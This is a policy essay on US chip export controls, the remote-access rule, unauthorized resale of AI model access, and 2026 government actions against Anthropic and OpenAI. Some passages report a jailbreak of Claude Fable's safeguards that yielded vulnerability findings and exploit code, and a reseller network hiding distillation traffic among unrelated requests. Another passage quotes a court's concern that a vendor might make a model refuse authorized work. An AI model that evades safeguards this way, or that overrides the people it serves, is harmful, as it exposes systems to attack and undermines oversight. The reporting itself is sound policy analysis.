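Renting restricted chips to Alibaba in Malaysia is legally different from shipping them to China without a license, which would have broken American export rules. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that those rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy. This is now less certain, because the November rule contains what Morrison Foerster's *BIS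 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements.

### From investigation to listing

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This timeline comes from the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), which announced no charges.

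The New York Times gave a less flattering account of the handover, reporting that Commerce stopped its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials denied that those leaders had interfered or told anyone to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

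The case became famous in November 2026 because of a scandal at Nvidia. Reuters reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that he resigned and that Nvidia reinstated him two weeks later. China called the spying accusation groundless, and the Justice Department has not said publicly whether it believes it. None of this is evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, but it drew attention to the company's absence from the BIS Entity List. BIS added it on November 23.

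BIS listed Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba's Apex. It had to name each company because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered the subsidiaries automatically. The listing is based on a risk of diversion, not a finding that diversion occurred, and does not identify any chips that might have reached the wrong users, as Bot Mutiny noted.

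Megaspeed says it obeys the law. In November it hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance with export rules, and it announced that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Neither step amounts to restructuring. Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to examine. The sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts were unclear when Liang wrote about the listing. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm.

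The chip count could still be useful, because BIS could check it by comparing the serial numbers in the law firm's inventory with Nvidia's sales records and sending its own inspectors to examine a sample. If every chip was where it should be, the risk that BIS cited would look much smaller. BIS would have more trouble establishing who had been using the chips, since that depends on customer records and computer logs that Megaspeed controls.

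### What the listing added

Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the listing made it harder for the company to get spare parts or buy chips from other suppliers. The listing did not take away the chips Megaspeed already had or forbid the company from renting them out.

The more immediate pressure may come from data center operators, because a reseller can't rent out its chips without floor space and electricity. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said its investment agency would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). Operators that want to keep receiving American chips have good reason to follow this advice, even though it isn't a ban.

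BIS could not have ordered Malaysian landlords to do this. The listing had more effect because another government chose to support it, whereas Beijing never supported Huawei's listing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also said he did not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" to get around American controls. Malaysia and Singapore both want to keep attracting data centers, which gives them a stronger motive to help Washington than to protect one reseller whose owners are hard to trace.

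### The remote-access rule

Even a successful listing stops only the resellers it names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) instead restricts a type of business. It took effect on November 19 and requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

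The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Newer chips score several times as much, so far fewer of them reach it. If Megaspeed had bought 115,000 chips as powerful as the H200, it would have had about 150 times the threshold.

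A Chinese developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H200s at each of ten data centers. But training one large model on all 7,000 would require connecting the sites, and the rule counts linked data centers together if they share resources and balance their workloads. The developer could still use separate sites for smaller experiments or for answering customers' questions, so the rule restricts training large models more effectively than it restricts other uses.

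The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the operator needs a license for the change. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review these applications case by case, whereas Megaspeed's entry carries a presumption of denial.

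Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. Resellers therefore do some of the screening that BIS would otherwise have to do by finding and naming suspicious customers one at a time. A Chinese company that rents through a new subsidiary in Singapore is still covered because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

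Separately, companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. The requirement could make it harder for a listed reseller to start again under another name. The listing alone would not stop Megaspeed from selling its chips to a new, unlisted company in Malaysia, but under the new rule the buyer would generally need a license.

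### Exemptions and ways around it

American companies do not need a license for shipments to the five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. The license requirement for serving Chinese customers also doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exempts much ordinary business, but an operator has to know what its customer is running, because the customer can use the same chips to recommend products and later to train a language model.

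The exemption for American companies depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, which doesn't necessarily show who controls it. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that looked American-owned but were under Chinese control. If that is right, a reseller could get around the new rule by finding a nominal American owner. BIS could narrow this gap by checking who appoints a company's managers and who lends it money, as the Treasury did before it lifted sanctions on Rusal.

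The government has also kept approving direct sales. According to Kenyon, it approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. There is a case for treating rentals and sales differently, since renting can give a developer newer chips than the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. But a Malaysian operator that turns away a Chinese customer may reasonably wonder why Nvidia can sell chips to the same company.

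Commerce issued the rule but did not write it. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end." But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already completing a rule on the subject, so it may have been less opposed than McGuire suggests. Resellers will have to guess how strictly Commerce will enforce a rule that it did not write and may not have wanted.

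### Early effects on developers and data centers

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026. One source said the new restrictions could delay the model, which was already late, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Zhipu released in November.

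These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's depends on a complete loss of access that may never happen. Still, they suggest that restricting resellers could slow a developer more than listing the developer does. Zhipu kept releasing stronger models after it was listed, partly because it could still rent chips.

The Business Times reported that data center operators in Asia have started offering American companies the capacity that Chinese customers were using. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lost Chinese demand may have contributed, but a month of prices is weak evidence, since new data centers opening elsewhere would also lower prices.

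License requirements could slow Moonshot down without changing its conduct. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could reserve rental licenses for developers that let an auditor check their training data. The published rule does not offer licenses on those terms, so a developer has more reason to look for other chips than to reform.

### The market for model access

Developers refuse to sell to some customers. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and in 2024 it began blocking traffic from countries it doesn't support. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in places such as China, wherever those companies operate. This is like a private 50 percent rule. Anthropic can apply it without a committee vote or evidence of misconduct, but it has to find out who owns a customer that may have a strong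 reason to lie about it.

Unauthorized resellers sell model access to people these bans exclude. A seller generally controls many accounts and charges customers to pass their requests through them. Many buyers are probably ordinary programmers who want a good coding assistant. Others are developers collecting outputs for distillation. Anthropic found that one network mixed these developers' requests with unrelated traffic, which made the distillation requests harder to spot. The seller can also read everything customers send and may substitute a cheaper model without telling them.

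BIS did not list any model reseller over the campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February 2026. Its only additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026 were Megaspeed and the six companies linked to it. There is also no well-known case of the Treasury sanctioning a company for reselling access to AI models. The House bill on model theft could change that if it became law, because it also covers suppliers of false accounts.

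An entity listing would be a poor tool for this market. BIS has long held that no export takes place when someone abroad uses software on an American server without being able to download it. The remote-access rule narrows that position but doesn't overturn it, so an American developer could probably still serve a listed reseller lawfully. Blocking sanctions would forbid that, but the developer has already banned the reseller and serves it only because it doesn't recognize the reseller's accounts. A legal prohibition would not help the developer recognize them.

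### What a reseller has to lose

| Type of reseller | What it could lose | What an entity listing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reseller | Chips, leases, loans and large customers | Cuts off new chips and parts, and may scare away landlords |
| Authorized model reseller | Its contract with the developer and its other business | Nothing if it is American, because BIS can't list US persons |
| Unauthorized model reseller | Accounts, a website and a list of customers | Very little |

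Debt makes a compute reseller especially vulnerable. Suppose a reseller buys chips for 100, mostly with borrowed money, and rents them out for 45 a year. It pays 10 for space and electricity and 25 to its lender, which leaves 10. If it loses a quarter of its rental income, it can no longer cover its costs. The chips also lose value each time Nvidia releases a better one, so the company can't simply wait for the politics to change. Its lender might take over and drop the customers that officials objected to, much as Sandvine's lenders did.

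That outcome is less likely if the lender is also the customer. Apex, which had the financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, belongs to Alibaba, and a Chinese technology company that needs computing power has no reason to make its supplier turn away Chinese customers. Officials would need to see the loan agreements to know whether Apex was an important source of money. If it was, Megaspeed may resemble Huawei, which had patient backers, more than Sandvine.

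A small seller of model access can reopen cheaply under a new name after a designation. Suppose it earns 2 units of money a month, and each designation costs it half a month's income plus 1 unit to set up a new website and accounts, for a total of 2 units. If officials take a year to find and list each new name, designation works like a tax of about 8 percent on the seller's annual income of 24 units, which most sellers would pay to stay in business.

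A sanctioned reseller could move its business to another company, a problem the Treasury has already faced with web hosting. In July 2025 it sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to cybercriminals. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it described as a front for moving Aeza's business out of reach. A reseller of model access could move more easily than Aeza, which had servers and network addresses to transfer, because it can operate with much less infrastructure.

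As with Intellexa, designating the people behind a reseller would make more sense than designating its latest name. It could stop them from using banks and payment companies that follow American sanctions, whatever they call the business. It would have less effect on a seller who never deals in dollars and whose customers pay through Chinese payment apps. Prosecution is a stronger threat to anyone within reach of American courts, because a prison sentence is harder to escape than a listing. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged chip smuggling.

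### Listing resellers or checking customers

The alternative is to make developers and cloud providers find out who their customers are. Some already do this voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to provide a government-issued identity document before using some of its more advanced models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. That proposal covered rented computing infrastructure on which customers run their own software, so it would not have applied to someone who only sends questions to a finished model.

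Customer checks work better than listings against sellers who change names, because each new account has to pass a check. Anthropic found a network of 20,000 false accounts. If each had required an identity that cost $50 to steal or rent, replacing them all would have cost $1 million. That might not stop a developer with plenty of money, but it would raise the price for everyone else, and replacing a banned account would take more than a few minutes.

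The checks also burden honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 20,000 are false. If its check catches 90 percent of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it would flag 18,000 false accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Some honest customers would lose access because they had no passport or ran a small company with a complicated ownership structure. Others would object to giving an AI company their identity documents, with good reason if the company stored them insecurely.

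A sensible compromise is to apply stricter checks to customers who use more. The remote-access rule does this for chips by setting a threshold. A developer could do it for model access by checking ownership only when an organization buys a large volume or when many accounts behave as if one person controlled them. Most programmers would then face no ownership check, but the developer would also miss a network that kept each account small. To catch such networks, developers would need to share information about payment details and traffic patterns, as banks do with suspected fraud.

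Authorized resellers should run the same customer checks as the developer. Otherwise, customers who misrepresent themselves will move from the developer's website to a cloud provider that asks fewer questions. The developer can require these checks in its contract and ask for evidence that the reseller is complying. A large cloud company has a strong commercial reason to agree, because losing the right to sell a leading model would cost it far more than checking its customers.

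Designations are most useful for resellers that fail such checks deliberately and have something to lose. The remote-access rule follows this approach by setting a general standard and threatening to add people who help others evade it to the Entity List. A data center operator can then avoid conduct that would get it listed, which Megaspeed could not easily do when renting chips to Chinese companies seemed lawful. For the threat to work, BIS will have to list operators within weeks or months of their breaking the rule, before they can sell their chips and close.

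## Can a government put the same pressure on AI developers at home?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't put Anthropic or OpenAI on the Entity List, because it may not add US persons. The Trump administration still restricted both companies in 2026. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, but Anthropic kept the limits. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company changed its safeguards, and the models were back within three weeks. OpenAI narrowed a launch that month at the White House's request.

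### Tools that reach an American company

Procurement law is the mildest of these tools. A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon bar a product from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it, but the company can still sell to everyone else.

Commerce can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify a company that it needs a license for previously unrestricted exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

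If a company ignores the letter, BIS can fine it or issue a denial order, which can name Americans as well as foreigners. A denial order would mostly leave a developer free to serve customers at home but could end its foreign business. There is no public sign that BIS has ever issued one against a leading AI developer, but the possibility gives a company good reason to obey a letter before contesting it.

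### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. A dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to an internal platform called GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and the company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

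Hegseth first announced that no defense contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers and sell to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But at a hearing in July, the government's lawyer told the judge that this broad ban was no longer part of the case, according to notes published by Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security.

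The formal designation of March 3 was narrower. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors could not use it for Pentagon work, though they could use it for other customers.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing.

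The second designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to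 agree to the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for buying from another vendor. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. A commander doesn't want to learn in the middle of an operation that the software won't perform a task. But this doesn't explain why a contractor's accountants should also have had to stop using Claude, as Hegseth's first announcement would have required.

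There is no public sign that the designation led Anthropic to drop either prohibition from its terms. The pressure may have affected its competitors more, since OpenAI signed an agreement to supply classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

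On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

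Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. The letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

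The two explanations fit together, because a foreign spy agency would value a tool like that. It is less clear whether Fable gave such an agency anything new. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

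The legal basis was new too, and it departed from BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it unprecedented to extend export controls to providing access to a model. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

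Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments, whose votes can keep a foreign firm on the Entity List for years, therefore had no formal say in whether to restrict an American firm.

Commerce relented in stages, allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations on June 26 and withdrawing the June 12 controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation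 (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear how much the 18 days of controls improved safety.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell them about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The June 30 letter, which Spencer Fane examined, reserves the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. It doesn't define either condition or provide for a hearing or an appeal.

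### OpenAI gets a request instead of an order

Two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it offered the model to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved.

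OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The administration cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later. Commerce had just switched off a competitor's models, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic for the order because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI weakens that theory, since officials were also worried about OpenAI's model. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching.

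### A licensing system in practice?

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. One section calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it.

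In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that joins may still share its models with other governments. Conner argues the point at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but a developer that has seen the June order will treat the next request as a requirement. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

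The administration denies that it licenses models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, but also that officials were now deciding who got early access. Kessler told Congress that the government assesses the risks itself and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

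The case for acting this way is stronger than those answers suggest. Writing a rule takes months, and a model that can break into computer systems could do a lot of damage before the public comment period closed. Most models also need no intervention, so a general rule might burden every developer to stop one bad release. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The interruptions were also short, and neither company lost nearly as much as Sandvine did.

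But Kessler also warned at the hearing that BIS can "limit the dissemination of the models" of any developer that doesn't follow the approach in the executive order. Here he comes close to conceding Conner's point. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer could at least read the standard, apply, and appeal a refusal.

### More leverage, and more resistance

The June order worked much faster than any of the foreign cases, even the ban that halted ZTE's main operations within weeks. The Entity List and the ZTE ban cut off a company's supplies, so it could keep operating for a while on its existing stock, but the letter to Anthropic stopped the company from delivering its product. An American developer also can't rebuild around suppliers outside the U.S. government's control, as Huawei did.

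Much of the harm fell on other people, as it did when Washington sanctioned Rusal. Customers around the world lost Fable without warning, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. Those customers gave Anthropic support that few blacklisted foreign firms have. In the Pentagon case, its supporters included technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

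Anthropic could also argue that the Pentagon had violated its right to free speech, and Judge Lin agreed. But courts are less help against Commerce's export controls, as listed foreign firms have found. Courts are also slow. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, while the June order lasted 18 days. A company that loses its main product has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule.

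The two disputes probably ended differently because officials asked for different things. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits it had defended in public, and the direct cost of refusing was a $200 million contract and some contractors' business. Commerce wanted better safeguards and closer cooperation from a company that already advertised both, and refusing would have kept its best models off the market. G42 was in a similar position to the second company when it gave up its Chinese holdings, since it had already planned part of the change and wanted what Washington could offer.

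### Can unpublished criteria change safety practice?

Officials can check a developer's promises more easily than they can check Sandvine's exit from Egypt, because CAISI can test the model and its safeguards directly. Some of Anthropic's commitments could therefore last. Others extend work it was already doing, including nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government, so the June order is not the only reason for them.

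Safety work is a worse investment for developers when the government keeps its standard secret. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a model for a month would cost a developer $50 million, that the developer sees a 40 percent chance of this, and that better safeguards cost $10 million. If a published standard guaranteed that a model with those safeguards could stay on the market, the safeguards would save the developer $20 million on average, twice what they cost. If the standard were secret, the developer might think the safeguards would lower the risk only to 30 percent. They would then save $5 million on average, less than they cost, and the developer would do better to spend $3 million on a lobbying campaign that lowered the risk by the same amount.

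A vague threat can make a nervous company more careful than a clear rule would, and developers have other reasons to prevent misuse. But the company may focus on the wrong risks. Anthropic spent part of June blocking a technique that, by its own tests, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. An order like this could also discourage researchers, including a developer's partners, from reporting flaws, because a report could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

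The government could publish more without helping attackers. Tech Policy Press suggested that officials keep their test questions classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Anthropic has proposed a scale that would score ways around a model's safeguards by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on new ability. A developer shouldn't grade its own failures, but CAISI could adopt a scale like this and apply it to every company.

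Conner wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Officials could still act within hours, but they would have to explain their decision to someone other than the company. A law would also cover Google and Meta, which made none of the promises in Anthropic's letter, and it would still apply after Lutnick leaves office.
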